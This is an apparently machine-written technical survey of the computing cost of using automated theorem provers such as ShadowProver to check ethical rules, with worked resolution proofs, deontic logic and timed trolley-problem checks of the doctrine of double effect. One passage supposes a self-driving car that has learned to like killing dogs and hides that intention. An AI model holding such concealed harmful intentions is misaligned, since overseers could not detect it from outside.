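# The computational cost of using automated theorem provers to check ethical conditions in machine decisions

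## How a theorem prover checks whether an action is permitted

Machine ethics studies how to make computers and robots respect moral rules. One method uses an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof that one statement follows from others. The designers write an ethical principle as formulas in a formal logic, then add general knowledge and a description of the situation. When the machine proposes an action, the prover tries to derive a verdict from these formulas, and the action is allowed or blocked accordingly. This takes computing time, which may be limited when the machine has to act soon.

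Systems usually split the work among a planner that proposes the action, a translator that produces the formulas, the prover, and a gate that acts on the prover's result. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes such a gate, a guard module that compares each proposed action with the kinds of action that a separate moral module has found permissible. If the action does not fit, the guard blocks it and may make the decision module choose again, so a single decision can require several checks.

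Researchers first proposed the prover-based method around 2005. The programme for an autumn 2005 symposium on machine ethics, held by the AI research association AAAI (2005), lists a paper on mechanized deontic logic for robots. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Another paper there, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), drew on Kant to propose that a machine could classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing the maxim behind each for consistency. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) made a fuller case in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They wanted robots to take only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic".

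Researchers argued in 2006 that logic is the natural medium for machine ethics because ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason over them. People choose the ethical code and can read it. A proof also supports trust in a way that testing cannot, since a robot may behave well in every trial and still go wrong in the next case. The researchers expected to translate the proofs into ordinary English for human overseers. Speed worried them somewhat, because reasoning tends to be slower in more expressive logics. They guessed that a robot would need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought existing provers could handle fast enough, but they gave no running times for their own example. *Formal Raising* (2026) reviews a later framework by Priya and Rao, who added operators for time and used theorem proving to check fairness and explainability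 in a loan-prediction system.

### A worked example

The formulas that go into the prover form the premise set, Γ for short, and the statement to prove is the goal. Bringsjord and colleagues put into Γ the ethical code itself, general truths (the relation "later than" is transitive, for instance) and local facts such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. A very small Γ might hold one rule, "giving a drug to a patient allergic to it is forbidden", and one fact, "patient p is allergic to drug d". The goal is "giving d to p is forbidden". In symbols:

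- Rule: ∀x ∀y (Allergic(x, y) → Forbidden(give(y, x)))
- Fact: Allergic(p, d)
- Goal: Forbidden(give(d, p))

The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is at least one", and the arrow means "if … then". The rule therefore covers every patient x and every drug y, and the prover has to work out which patient and which drug are relevant.

Many provers work by refutation. They assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. This works because a goal follows from the premises Γ exactly when the premises and the goal's negation cannot all be true together. Checking whether formulas can all be true together is a satisfiability test, so a prover can test whether a goal follows by testing satisfiability. In the refutation below, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

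1. The prover rewrites the rule as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold: ¬Allergic(x, y) ∨ Forbidden(give(y, x)).
2. The fact is already a clause: Allergic(p, d).
3. The negated goal is the third clause: ¬Forbidden(give(d, p)).
4. The prover matches clause 1 with clause 2 by setting x to p and y to d. The first alternative in clause 1 now contradicts clause 2, so the second must hold: Forbidden(give(d, p)).
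5. Clause 4 contradicts clause 3. No alternatives remain, and the prover has derived the empty clause, which is false in every situation. The goal follows.

The matching in step 4 is called unification. Steps 4 and 5 use an inference rule called resolution, which derives "C or D" from "C or A" and "not A or D". Bentkamp and Blanchette, in *Finding Mathematical Proofs Using Computers*, justify the rule by cases. If A is true, D must be true, and if A is false, C must be true, so "C or D" always holds when both premises do.

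If Γ does not mention a patient q, the prover cannot derive that giving d to q is forbidden. A model finder, a program that searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the goal is false, can show why by describing such a situation, perhaps one in which q has no allergy and anyone may give q the drug. But the prover cannot derive that giving d to q is not forbidden either, because the premises do not rule out an allergy or some other prohibition. The designer has to decide what the gate should do when neither verdict follows. A gate that permits any action the prover cannot show to be forbidden would give q the drug. A gate built to the 2006 proposal requires a proof of permission, so it would withhold the drug until someone supplied a record that q has no allergy and a rule that allergy is the only ground for refusal. This second design needs more premises, but it is more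 cautious as long as withholding the drug does no harm.

### Obligation, permission and belief

In the example, "Forbidden" is an ordinary predicate, which the prover treats no differently from "red" or "heavy". Γ could also contain Obligatory(give(d, p)), and the prover would find no contradiction, because nothing connects the two predicates. Modal operators build this connection into the logic. A modal operator qualifies a whole statement, so Oφ means "it ought to be that φ". Standard deontic logic defines Pφ, "φ is permitted", as ¬O¬φ, and has the axiom Oφ → Pφ, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The allergy rule becomes ∀x ∀y (Allergic(x, y) → O¬Give(y, x)). *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) gives the everyday example that anyone who hears that a student must submit an assignment infers that the student may submit it. First-order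 logic, which has predicates and quantifiers but no modal operators, yields that inference only with an extra axiom.

Some principles depend on what the agent believes or intends when it acts. One is the doctrine of double effect, which permits certain harmful side effects that the agent does not intend. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) therefore attach an agent and a time to each operator, so that B(a, t, φ) means "agent a believes at time t that φ". They also need quantifiers to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

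Refutation also works with operators. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, used a hospital scenario from Bringsjord and colleagues in which one robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay a second patient's pain medication. The most humane of four candidate codes says that both robots ought to refrain, and a further formula marks the outcome as best if both do. To test whether the code guarantees that outcome, Furbach and colleagues combined it with about a dozen formulas and the statement that some permitted course of events lacks the best outcome. No situation satisfies all of these at once, so the guarantee holds. The theorem prover Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show this and a second reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds, both on unspecified hardware.

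### How long a search can take

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a search ends when the program finds a proof, detects that none exists, or runs out of resources. The choice of logic strongly affects which of these happens. A logic is decidable if some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. Propositional logic, which joins whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", is decidable. First-order logic is only semi-decidable, which means that a suitable prover eventually finds any proof that exists but may run forever when there is none. Even one harmless-looking premise can cause an endless search. Suppose Γ states that every order has an earlier order authorising it. From a single order o, a prover can derive an order that authorised o, then one that authorised that, and so on, without ever establishing that the goal has no proof.

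For decidable logics, one can ask how the number of steps grows with the input size n. Growth is linear if doubling the input doubles the number of steps. It is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if each added item multiplies the number of steps, as in 2ⁿ.

| Input size n | Linear, n steps | Polynomial, n² steps | Exponential, 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
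|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

A crude satisfiability test takes exponential time because it goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of truth values for n statements. For semi-decidable logics, no computable function of the input's size, exponential or otherwise, gives a time after which a prover can safely conclude that there is no proof.

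These are worst cases, and a good search strategy often performs far better. Bentkamp and Blanchette consider a contradictory set of six clauses. One states that at least one of a, b, c, d and e is true, and the other five each deny one of those letters. A prover that applies resolution in every possible way, removing one letter at a time from the long clause, derives 30 intermediate clauses before it reaches the contradiction. A prover that removes the letters in a fixed order derives four. With twenty letters, the two strategies would derive 1,048,574 and 19 intermediate clauses, respectively.

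Checking a finished proof takes much less computation than finding one. A checker confirms that each line follows from the stated earlier lines by the stated rule, so the work depends on the length of the proof and always finishes. Mathematicians benefit from this difference when they use Sledgehammer, a tool that passes their problems to automatic provers. It first narrows perhaps 10,000 available facts to fewer than 1,000, because provers perform poorly when given too many premises. The provers then search for up to 30 seconds by default, and a separate program rechecks any proof they find.

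A person may not be able to follow the proof. Bringsjord and colleagues called resolution proofs "generally impenetrable to human beings" and wanted natural deduction instead, which is closer to the way mathematicians write. Anyone who wants both a fast resolution prover and a justification that a hospital's staff can read needs an extra step to translate the proof into that justification.

### Where the time goes

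Proof search is one part of the time and computation a decision takes. The machine has to obtain its facts before the search starts. In the drug example, it has to establish that p is allergic to d, perhaps by querying the patient's records or asking the patient.

A person or a program then has to encode the facts and the rules as formulas. A designer can write the allergy rule once, by hand, but the facts change with every patient. Language models have made it practical to automate the translation from ordinary language, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls autoformalization. The translation can take far longer than the proof. In a system described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which judges syllogisms (short two-premise arguments) with no ethical content, the solver took a median of 7 milliseconds per call, while the language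 models took between 1 and 5 seconds. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), extracting facts and rules from documents took 159 of 166 seconds on one set of questions, but on logic problems the solver stage took longer, at 93 seconds compared with 29 for extraction. The solver stage includes up to three rounds of retries, so some of the 93 seconds may have been spent repairing formulas.

If the ethical principle refers to harm or benefit, the machine also has to predict what each action would lead to. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a "consequence engine", a component of a robot's controller that simulates the outcomes of actions before an ethical logic selects one. Simulation takes more computation as the number of possible actions grows, and proof can too. Govindarajulu and colleagues want a reasoner to find the most ethical action available as well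 as approve a given one, and the simplest way to do that is to run a separate query for each candidate.

The last step is reading the prover's answer. A gate needs only a yes or a no, which takes almost no time, while an explanation in English takes longer. A published running time may cover the search alone or the whole chain from text to verdict, so times from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same stages. *VeriTrans* (2026) notes that most earlier systems of this kind rarely disclosed figures such as solver throughput.

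### What a proof establishes

A prover is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness guarantees that the verdict follows from Γ, but not that the facts are true or the principle is right. If the record of p's allergy is a clerical error, the proof that p must not receive the drug is still valid. One of the four codes in the hospital scenario, a crude utilitarian one, obliges the first robot to end a patient's life support so that others can have the organs. Given that code as a premise, a prover validly derives the obligation in a single step.

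Contradictory premises are more dangerous, because anything follows from them. The prover searches for a contradiction among the premises and the negated goal, and if the premises already conflict, it can reach the empty clause without using the goal. It would then "prove" that giving d to p is forbidden and, if asked, that it is permitted. The logic itself can produce such conflicts. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform an operation; it ought to be that if Jones performs it, Jones tells the patient so; if Jones does not perform it, Jones ought not to tell the patient so; and Jones does not perform it. This situation is possible, yet in standard deontic logic it follows both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that Jones ought not to, which contradicts one of the logic's axioms.

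Farjami and colleagues' system uses a separate check to guard against contradictory premises. A language model translates an argument into formulas, a program checks the syntax and the consistency of the premises, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL searches for a proof. If the search fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the argument, up to three times. On 103 test cases, 47 of them typical of bioethics, the best combination (GPT-4o with standard deontic logic) produced a verified argument in 77.67 percent of cases.

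In one case, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the statement to be proved is that the doctor ought to give it. After the first attempt failed, GPT-4o proposed a new premise that the doctor ought to treat whenever saving the patient's life matters most and the objection to treatment no longer counts. This premise nearly restates the conclusion, but the consistency check gives no grounds for rejecting it.

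## Checking the doctrine of double effect with ShadowProver

The doctrine of double effect is much harder to check than a rule about allergies because the machine has to work out what an action will cause, what the agent intends by it, and whether the harm is a means to the good or only a side effect. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine as formulas and checked two trolley problems against it with a theorem prover called ShadowProver. They timed the parts of the check separately, so their figures show which parts are slow.

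According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions of the principle all distinguish between causing grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end and causing it as a means to that end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because ordinary people seem to follow it. In a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, many participants chose between acting and not acting in a series of moral dilemmas, and their choices fitted the doctrine regardless of their ethical convictions and backgrounds.

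The informal version in the 2017 paper permits an action if five conditions hold. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its net benefit must exceed some positive threshold. The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. Finally, the agent must prefer not to be in a situation that calls for the action. The formal version omits this last, counterfactual condition, to which *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) is relevant.

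### Writing the doctrine in DCEC

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the other conditions in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a first-order logic with added operators for obligation and states of mind. Its first-order core is the event calculus, a standard set of axioms for working out how events change the world. A fluent is a state that can change, such as a trolley's position or whether a person is dead. The formula holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at moment t, and happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at t. Events start some fluents and end others. Every term has a type, such as Agent, Moment or Fluent, so a formula about people never applies to tracks.

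Besides the belief operator B(a, t, φ), DCEC has K for knowledge, D for desire and I for intention, which take the same form. The formula φ can itself contain operators, so DCEC can express what one agent knows about another's beliefs. Unlike in standard deontic logic, the obligation operator also takes a situation as an argument. O(a, t, σ, φ) means that in situation σ, agent a ought at time t to bring about φ. Tying each obligation to a situation prevents contradictions like those Chisholm's puzzle produces.

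DCEC's inference rules give the operators their meaning. One rule allows φ to be inferred from K(a, t, φ), so whatever an agent knows is true. Another derives intentions from obligations. If an agent believes that situation σ holds, believes that it ought to do something in σ, and in fact ought to do it, then the agent knows that it intends to do it. To add a new operator, a researcher only needs to supply rules for it.

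The check starts from a set of premises Γ, which may include anything the agent knows about the world, and a formula σ that describes the situation. It tests whether agent a may perform action α at time t, counting effects up to a horizon H. A utility function μ assigns a number to each fluent at each moment, positive for good fluents and negative for bad ones. In the conditions below, Init is the set of fluents that the action starts, and Term is the set that it ends. The symbol ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

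- F1, the action is not forbidden: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)).
- F2, the net utility exceeds a threshold γ: Γ ⊢ Σ from y = t+1 to H of [Σ over f in Init of μ(f, y) − Σ over f in Term of μ(f, y)] > γ.
- F3a, the agent intends at least one good effect: for some moment y after t and up to H, Γ ⊢ (∃f in Init: I(a, t, Holds(f, y))) ∨ (∃g in Term: I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y))), where f is a good fluent and g a bad one.
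- F3b, the agent intends no bad effect: for every such y, every bad f in Init and every good g in Term, Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y)).
- F4, no harm is a means to a good: for every bad f that holds at t₁ and every good g that holds at t₂, both after t and up to H, Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)). The sign ▷ means "is a means to", and three parallel formulas cover harms and goods that consist in a fluent's not holding.

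In F2, ending a bad fluent counts as a gain, because the formula subtracts a negative number. F3a also requires that the intended good effect be enough to satisfy F2 without any other good effect. F1 and F3b hold only when no proof exists, and showing that no proof exists is harder than finding one.

The F1 given here corrects the preprint, which has one more negation: Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). The formula O(…, ¬happens(…)) already means that the agent ought not to act, so an action fails the printed condition exactly when Γ proves that it is permitted. The preprint's gloss is "not forbidden", which requires the version without the extra negation. The same extra negation appears later in the paper, in the list of prohibitions that a system must disclose. But Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, write a prohibition as O(a,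 ¬α), with no negation in front of the O, so the 2017 form is almost certainly a slip.

### When harm counts as a means

F4 depends on a definition of "means", which neither the event calculus nor DCEC had. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose removing the things involved in the harm and checking whether the good still comes about. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

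The test has three steps. The first collects every name and function expression in the harmful fluent f into a set, ⊙(f). For the fluent married(jack, sister(mary)), the set contains jack, sister(mary) and mary. The second step keeps only the formulas in Γ that mention none of these terms. This reduced set, ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)), describes the world without those things. In the third step, the prover searches for a proof from the reduced set that the good fluent g does not hold at the later time t₂. By this test, throwing a stone at a window is a means to breaking it, since the window stays whole without the stone.

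The printed formula is wrong here too. It uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) as the premises for proving ¬Holds(g, t₂). But ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is already what remains of Γ after the formulas about the stone are removed, so subtracting it from Γ leaves only those formulas and discards the ones describing the rest of the world. The sentence that introduces the formula describes the opposite operation. Deleting "Γ −" corrects the error, which also appears in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's published version in the 2017 IJCAI proceedings.

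The paper calls even the repaired definition "far from perfect" and gives the example of hitting a window with a bat. The window is involved in the hitting, so the test removes it along with the bat, and no window then breaks. The same problem arises in medicine, where the harm and the good usually happen to the same person. Suppose a drug first makes patient p nauseous and later cures p. Removing every formula about p also removes the cure, so under the literal definition the nausea is a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the drug.

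The test also adds computing time, because the prover must reason again from a different set of premises for each combination of a harm and a good. The simple version assumes that nothing has two names. Without that assumption, the checker must also drop every formula containing a term that Γ proves equal to one of the removed terms, and finding those terms requires more proofs.

### Why knowledge cannot be an ordinary predicate

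The quickest way to automate all this would be to write K, B and I as ordinary predicates and give the formulas to an existing first-order prover. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a case about a murder. An agent a knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but a does not know that Moe is the killer. Nothing in this is contradictory, yet a first-order prover derives a contradiction:

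1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))), a premise.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)), a premise.
3. Moe = owner(knife), a premise.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)), from 1 and 3 by replacing owner(knife) with its equal.
5. A contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The error is in step 4. First-order logic lets equal terms replace each other everywhere, which is valid for facts about Moe but not for facts about what someone knows of him. Substitution also fails for belief and intention. An agent may intend to stop the man at the door without intending to stop its own operator, even if the two are the same man. Encoding modal operators as predicates is reportedly the fastest option, but its verdicts are worthless once such a contradiction arises.

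A second encoding avoids the contradiction by writing DCEC's inference rules as first-order axioms. The first-order prover then works through DCEC proofs as if it were executing a program. The encoding is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow". They give no running times for either encoding, so the comparison rests on their experience.

### ShadowProver's loop

ShadowProver is their way between the two. It leaves the ordinary logic to a fast first-order prover and keeps that prover away from anything inside an operator. The first-order prover is SNARK, which Mark Stickel wrote at the research institute SRI and which, in the words of Stickel's *snark* documentation (2025), is "geared toward dealing with large sets of assertions". Govindarajulu and colleagues set out the loop in their 2019 paper on the prover, and a shorter sketch appears in RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver*,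 a page by the laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute where the authors worked:

1. Replace each modal formula in the premises and the goal with a propositional atom, its "shadow". Operators nested inside it disappear along with it.
2. Give the result, which is now purely first-order, to SNARK.
3. If SNARK finds a proof, stop and return it.
4. If SNARK fails, go back to the original formulas, apply whatever modal rules fit them, and add the conclusions to the premises. This includes reasoning inside each agent's beliefs.
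5. If step 4 produced nothing new, report failure. Otherwise return to step 1.

Shadowing turns the murder case into three consistent premises: s₁, ¬s₂ and Moe = owner(knife). Because the atoms s₁ and s₂ have no internal structure, SNARK cannot substitute one name for the other inside them.

Replacing belief formulas with atoms also prevents SNARK from making valid inferences that depend on their contents. In an example from ShadowProver's Python interface, John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes both together. SNARK receives the two beliefs and the goal as three unrelated atoms, so it fails. ShadowProver then derives the conjunction from the contents of John's beliefs and adds his belief in it to the premises. On the second pass, the goal's atom, or shadow, is among the premises, so the proof is immediate.

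Proving the agent's intention in the trolley problem takes more steps. Γ contains formulas stating that the agent knows it is in the trolley situation, that it ought to save two people there, and that it believes it ought to. The goal is to prove that it intends to save them. SNARK cannot prove this from the shadows, so ShadowProver applies modal rules. The first derives the agent's belief that it is in the situation from its knowledge that it is. The rule for obligations then derives that the agent knows it intends to save the two people, and the rule that whatever is known is true derives the intention.

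The published algorithm assumes a first-order prover that returns "fail" whenever no proof exists, but no prover can do this for every input, because first-order logic is only semi-decidable. An implementation therefore needs a time limit on each call to SNARK, and ShadowProver may have to wait for that limit to expire before it applies the modal rules that a proof needs. If the limit is too short, SNARK may miss a proof that it would have found with more time. As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not proved the algorithm sound or complete. They also had not benchmarked it against other modal provers because, they said, no similar reasoner for DCEC existed.

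### The two trolley problems

In both problems, a runaway trolley is heading along track 1 towards two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop the trolley but kill P3. The doctrine is supposed to allow the switch and forbid the push.

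The trolley starts on track 1 at moment 0 and advances one position per moment. P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5. The switch sends the trolley from position 3 on track 1 to the start of track 2, where P3 stands at position 3. The push puts P3 at position 3 on track 1. Γ must also include axioms about what does not change, so that the prover can conclude, for instance, that an undisturbed trolley is at position 23 at moment 23.

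The utility function assigns −1 to each moment at which a given person is dead and 0 to everything else. The threshold γ is 0.5. No fluent has positive utility, so the only good effect is the absence of a death, and F3a can be satisfied only through its second half. The obligation to save P1 and P2 is a premise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive it from something more basic, but they note that experimenters give human subjects the same instruction outright.

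Because F2 adds up utilities moment by moment, its result can depend on the horizon. Suppose each death counts from the moment the trolley reaches the person, and compare the push with doing nothing. Up to moment 6, doing nothing loses five units of utility (three for P1 and two for P2), and pushing loses four for P3. The gain of 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so F2 passes. Up to moment 5, each option loses three units, so there is no gain and F2 fails. The authors describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, but under this way of counting it makes the push easier to justify. They do not state the horizon they used.

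F1, F3a and F3b hold in both problems. The agent who pushes intends only to save P1 and P2, and the premises do not imply an intention that P3 should die. The cases therefore differ morally only in F4. The test for F4 removes every formula that mentions P3, including the formula for the push, which names P3 as the person pushed. Without the push, the trolley kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means and F4 fails. The formula for the switch names only the trolley and the two tracks, so it is not removed, P1 and P2 still live, and F4 holds.

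This gives the right answers, but they depend on how the designer writes the scenario. If track 2 were named trackOf(P3), the formula for the switch would mention P3 too, and the test would remove the switch and reject it.

The table gives the running times in seconds. The simulations use the event calculus to work out what happens with and without the action, and they supply the figures for F2.

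| Problem | Formulas in Γ | Simulation, no action | Simulation, with action | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 | 1.116 | 0.49 |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.055 |

ShadowProver took a further 0.57 seconds for F1, F3a and F3b over the two problems combined.

The four simulations took 3.11 seconds in total and the proofs of the ethical conditions took about 1.12 seconds, so simulation accounted for nearly three quarters of the time. Speeding up ShadowProver alone would have helped only a little. But the simulation without any action is the same for every option in a given situation, so a machine comparing several options needs to run it only once.

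The F4 check was about nine times faster for the push, where the condition fails, than for the switch, where it holds. The paper does not explain the gap. A plausible reason is that one harm serving as a means is enough to fail the condition, but the checker has to rule this out for every combination of harm and good before the condition passes.

These short times come from a small test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not name the computer or give the number of runs, and two problems with nearly the same number of formulas cannot show a trend. The times also exclude the work of writing the formulas by hand.

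They also leave out the agent's intentions, in the sense that these must already be in Γ or follow from it. Intentions cannot be derived from utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but few people intend to do it, because they know they will probably not succeed. In another of the paper's examples, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only that car's action violates the doctrine, though the two look identical from outside. According to the paper, nobody can therefore check a complete black box for compliance, and the system must at least disclose its intentions and prohibitions.

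A conventional planner comes closer to meeting that requirement because its goal is explicit. For planners, the paper sketches a way to identify means that needs less computation. It treats one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action brings about the second. A program can check this by reading through the plan, with no proof search. The test is less accurate, however, because it counts any precondition of an early action as a means to every effect of later actions, even when the two are unrelated.

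### Guns and honesty

The same group has reported two later sets of timings. In the 2021 paper on mass shootings, Bringsjord and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a gun and locks it when firing would be wrong. They hold that killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from achieving any future goal, so their central definition is of prevention. Roughly, x prevents y from achieving a goal if x knows that y wants and intends to achieve it, knows that y plans an action that will succeed unless x interferes, knows that one of x's own actions would block it, and performs that action. A further premise forbids preventing people from achieving their goals unless the doctrine of double effect overrides the ban.

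In the first simulation, a would-be murderer tries to fire. ShadowProver proves that firing is forbidden and finds no proof of an override, so the gun locks. In the second, the person firing would kill the attacker to save four members of law enforcement, and ShadowProver proves that the gun must not lock. The first result took less than a second and the second took 3 seconds, on an Apple laptop and "without any human-engineered optimization". The second presumably took longer because it needs a proof that the doctrine sanctions the killing. Neither time includes finding out who is holding the gun and what that person intends, which the AI has to know before ShadowProver can begin.

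The other timing comes from virtue ethics, in which the right action is the one a virtuous person would perform. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) formalises a version in which people learn virtues by imitating those they admire. An agent admires another's action if it is pleased by the action and believes that the action's total utility, summed as in F2, is positive. Someone whose actions the agent admires often enough becomes an exemplar. The agent then adopts the traits it believes its exemplars have, where a trait is a pattern of acting in the same way across several similar situations.

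The researchers added rules for all this to ShadowProver and tested them on a small marketplace example. Agent a, whom agent d regards as an exemplar, has one new item and one old item and describes both truthfully. From these two observations, d learns the general habit of reporting what it believes, and when someone asks d about a third item, it answers honestly. ShadowProver produced the answer in 3.6 seconds on unspecified hardware. That time includes learning the habit as well as applying it, so it can't be compared with the time needed to check one action.

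### Whether the extra logic is worth its cost

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that they "will eventually run into efficiency issues", because DCEC includes all of first-order logic, which is already undecidable. They suggest storing common proof patterns in a library so that the prover need not find them again. They are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software and formalise physics routinely overcome the same obstacle. The comparison is only partly fair, since engineers who verify software can usually let a prover run overnight or supply a missing step themselves.

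A simpler logic might avoid the problem. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) and Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) had already written working programs that apply the doctrine of double effect. Both groups used logic programming, in which the computer answers queries by chaining together facts and if-then rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya used counterfactuals to test whether a harm is a means, while Berreby's group deliberately avoided them. If programs like these are sufficient, DCEC's operators and ShadowProver's repeated passes add unnecessary computation.

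Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that both systems lack operators that block substitution, so the systems risk the knife-owner contradiction when they have to represent knowledge, belief or intention. They also argue that the doctrine needs quantifiers over utilities and inside the contents of beliefs. They call Pereira and Saptawijaya's modelling "truly excellent" for the propositional level, but consider that level "insufficiently expressive".

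This argument is persuasive for the doctrine in general but weaker for the trolley problems, which involve three people, two tracks and a few moments that a logic program could simply list. The simple means test even assumes that nothing has two names, which rules out the premise that Moe is the owner of the knife. The gun simulations make a better case for DCEC, since the definition of prevention depends on what one person knows about another's goals and plans. It is unclear how much running time the extra expressive power adds, because the 2017 paper gives no times for the rival programs on the same problems.

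The group has since moved further from simple logics. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, call an exclusive focus on first-order logic "crippling" and want reasoners that routinely tackle undecidable problems. Their example is a military squad deciding whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside. A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person who is both inside and not inside. A soldier's radar picks up two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, but the repaired drone then finds that they are civilians with a car engine. An adjudicating program weighs the reports and concludes, with the third of four levels of confidence, that the net-utility condition fails, so the squad may not destroy the building.

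The example shows a practical use for belief operators. Recording the faulty drone's contradictory report as something the drone believes keeps the adjudicator's own premises consistent. If the report were added as a plain premise, the contradiction would make every verdict worthless. The researchers had implemented only part of this reasoning in ShadowProver.

### The prover since 2017

ShadowProver soon became a component of other systems. Spectra, a planner built on it, finds sequences of actions that lead to a goal, which can be any DCEC formula. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) describes using both programs to run a room that reasons about the people in it, and gives the example "Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table." Rozek and Bringsjord published a fuller account of the planner in 2024, according to RAIR Lab's *Spectra* page.

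By 2019 the prover was available as a Java library with a Python interface and as part of HyperSlate, a program that helps people construct proofs. Its designers kept SNARK because it handles simple arithmetic and accepts add-on procedures, though they planned to try other first-order provers. In the same year Govindarajulu and colleagues described a version of the doctrine that allows self-sacrifice. It lets the agent use a harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm will fall only on itself. It also changes the first two conditions to require that the agent believe the action is permitted and sufficiently beneficial. Changing these conditions probably makes the check slower, because shadowing hides a utility sum inside a belief from SNARK on the first pass, and the prover has to do the arithmetic within the agent's beliefs.

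RAIR Lab's current copy of ShadowProver still relies on SNARK. It requires Java 8, released in 2014, and has failed on newer versions, according to its instructions. A later program, *Eminence Prover*, keeps the shadowing technique but reasons in a higher-order logic and uses several provers instead of one.

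## How running time grows as premises are added

A resolution prover cannot determine in advance which premises a proof will need. It takes a clause, combines it with the clauses it has already processed, keeps whatever follows, and takes another. It does this even with premises that the eventual proof doesn't use. There are 741 possible pairs among 39 clauses and 75,855 among 390, so ten times as many clauses make about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs do not match, and a good prover uses an index to skip those quickly. Irrelevant premises slow the prover significantly when they do match something, because every match produces a new clause to combine with the others.

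The drug-allergy example shows how fast these clauses can accumulate. Suppose a hospital has n patients, each allergic to a different drug. The original rule is about one patient at a time, so it yields n prohibitions, and a question about patient p needs only one of them. Now suppose some drugs come as a spray that everyone on the ward breathes in. The designers add a rule about pairs of patients, in which ∧ means "and":

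∀x ∀y ∀z ∀w (OnWard(x, w) ∧ OnWard(y, w) ∧ Allergic(y, z) → Forbidden(spray(z, x)))

Spraying drug z for patient x is forbidden if any patient y on x's ward is allergic to z. When all n patients share one ward, x and y can each be any of them, which makes n² prohibitions. A later rule that compares two prohibitions, perhaps to find the less serious one, could apply to n⁴ pairs.

| Patients | Facts (a ward and an allergy each) | Conclusions about one patient | Conclusions about pairs | Comparisons of two such conclusions |
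|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

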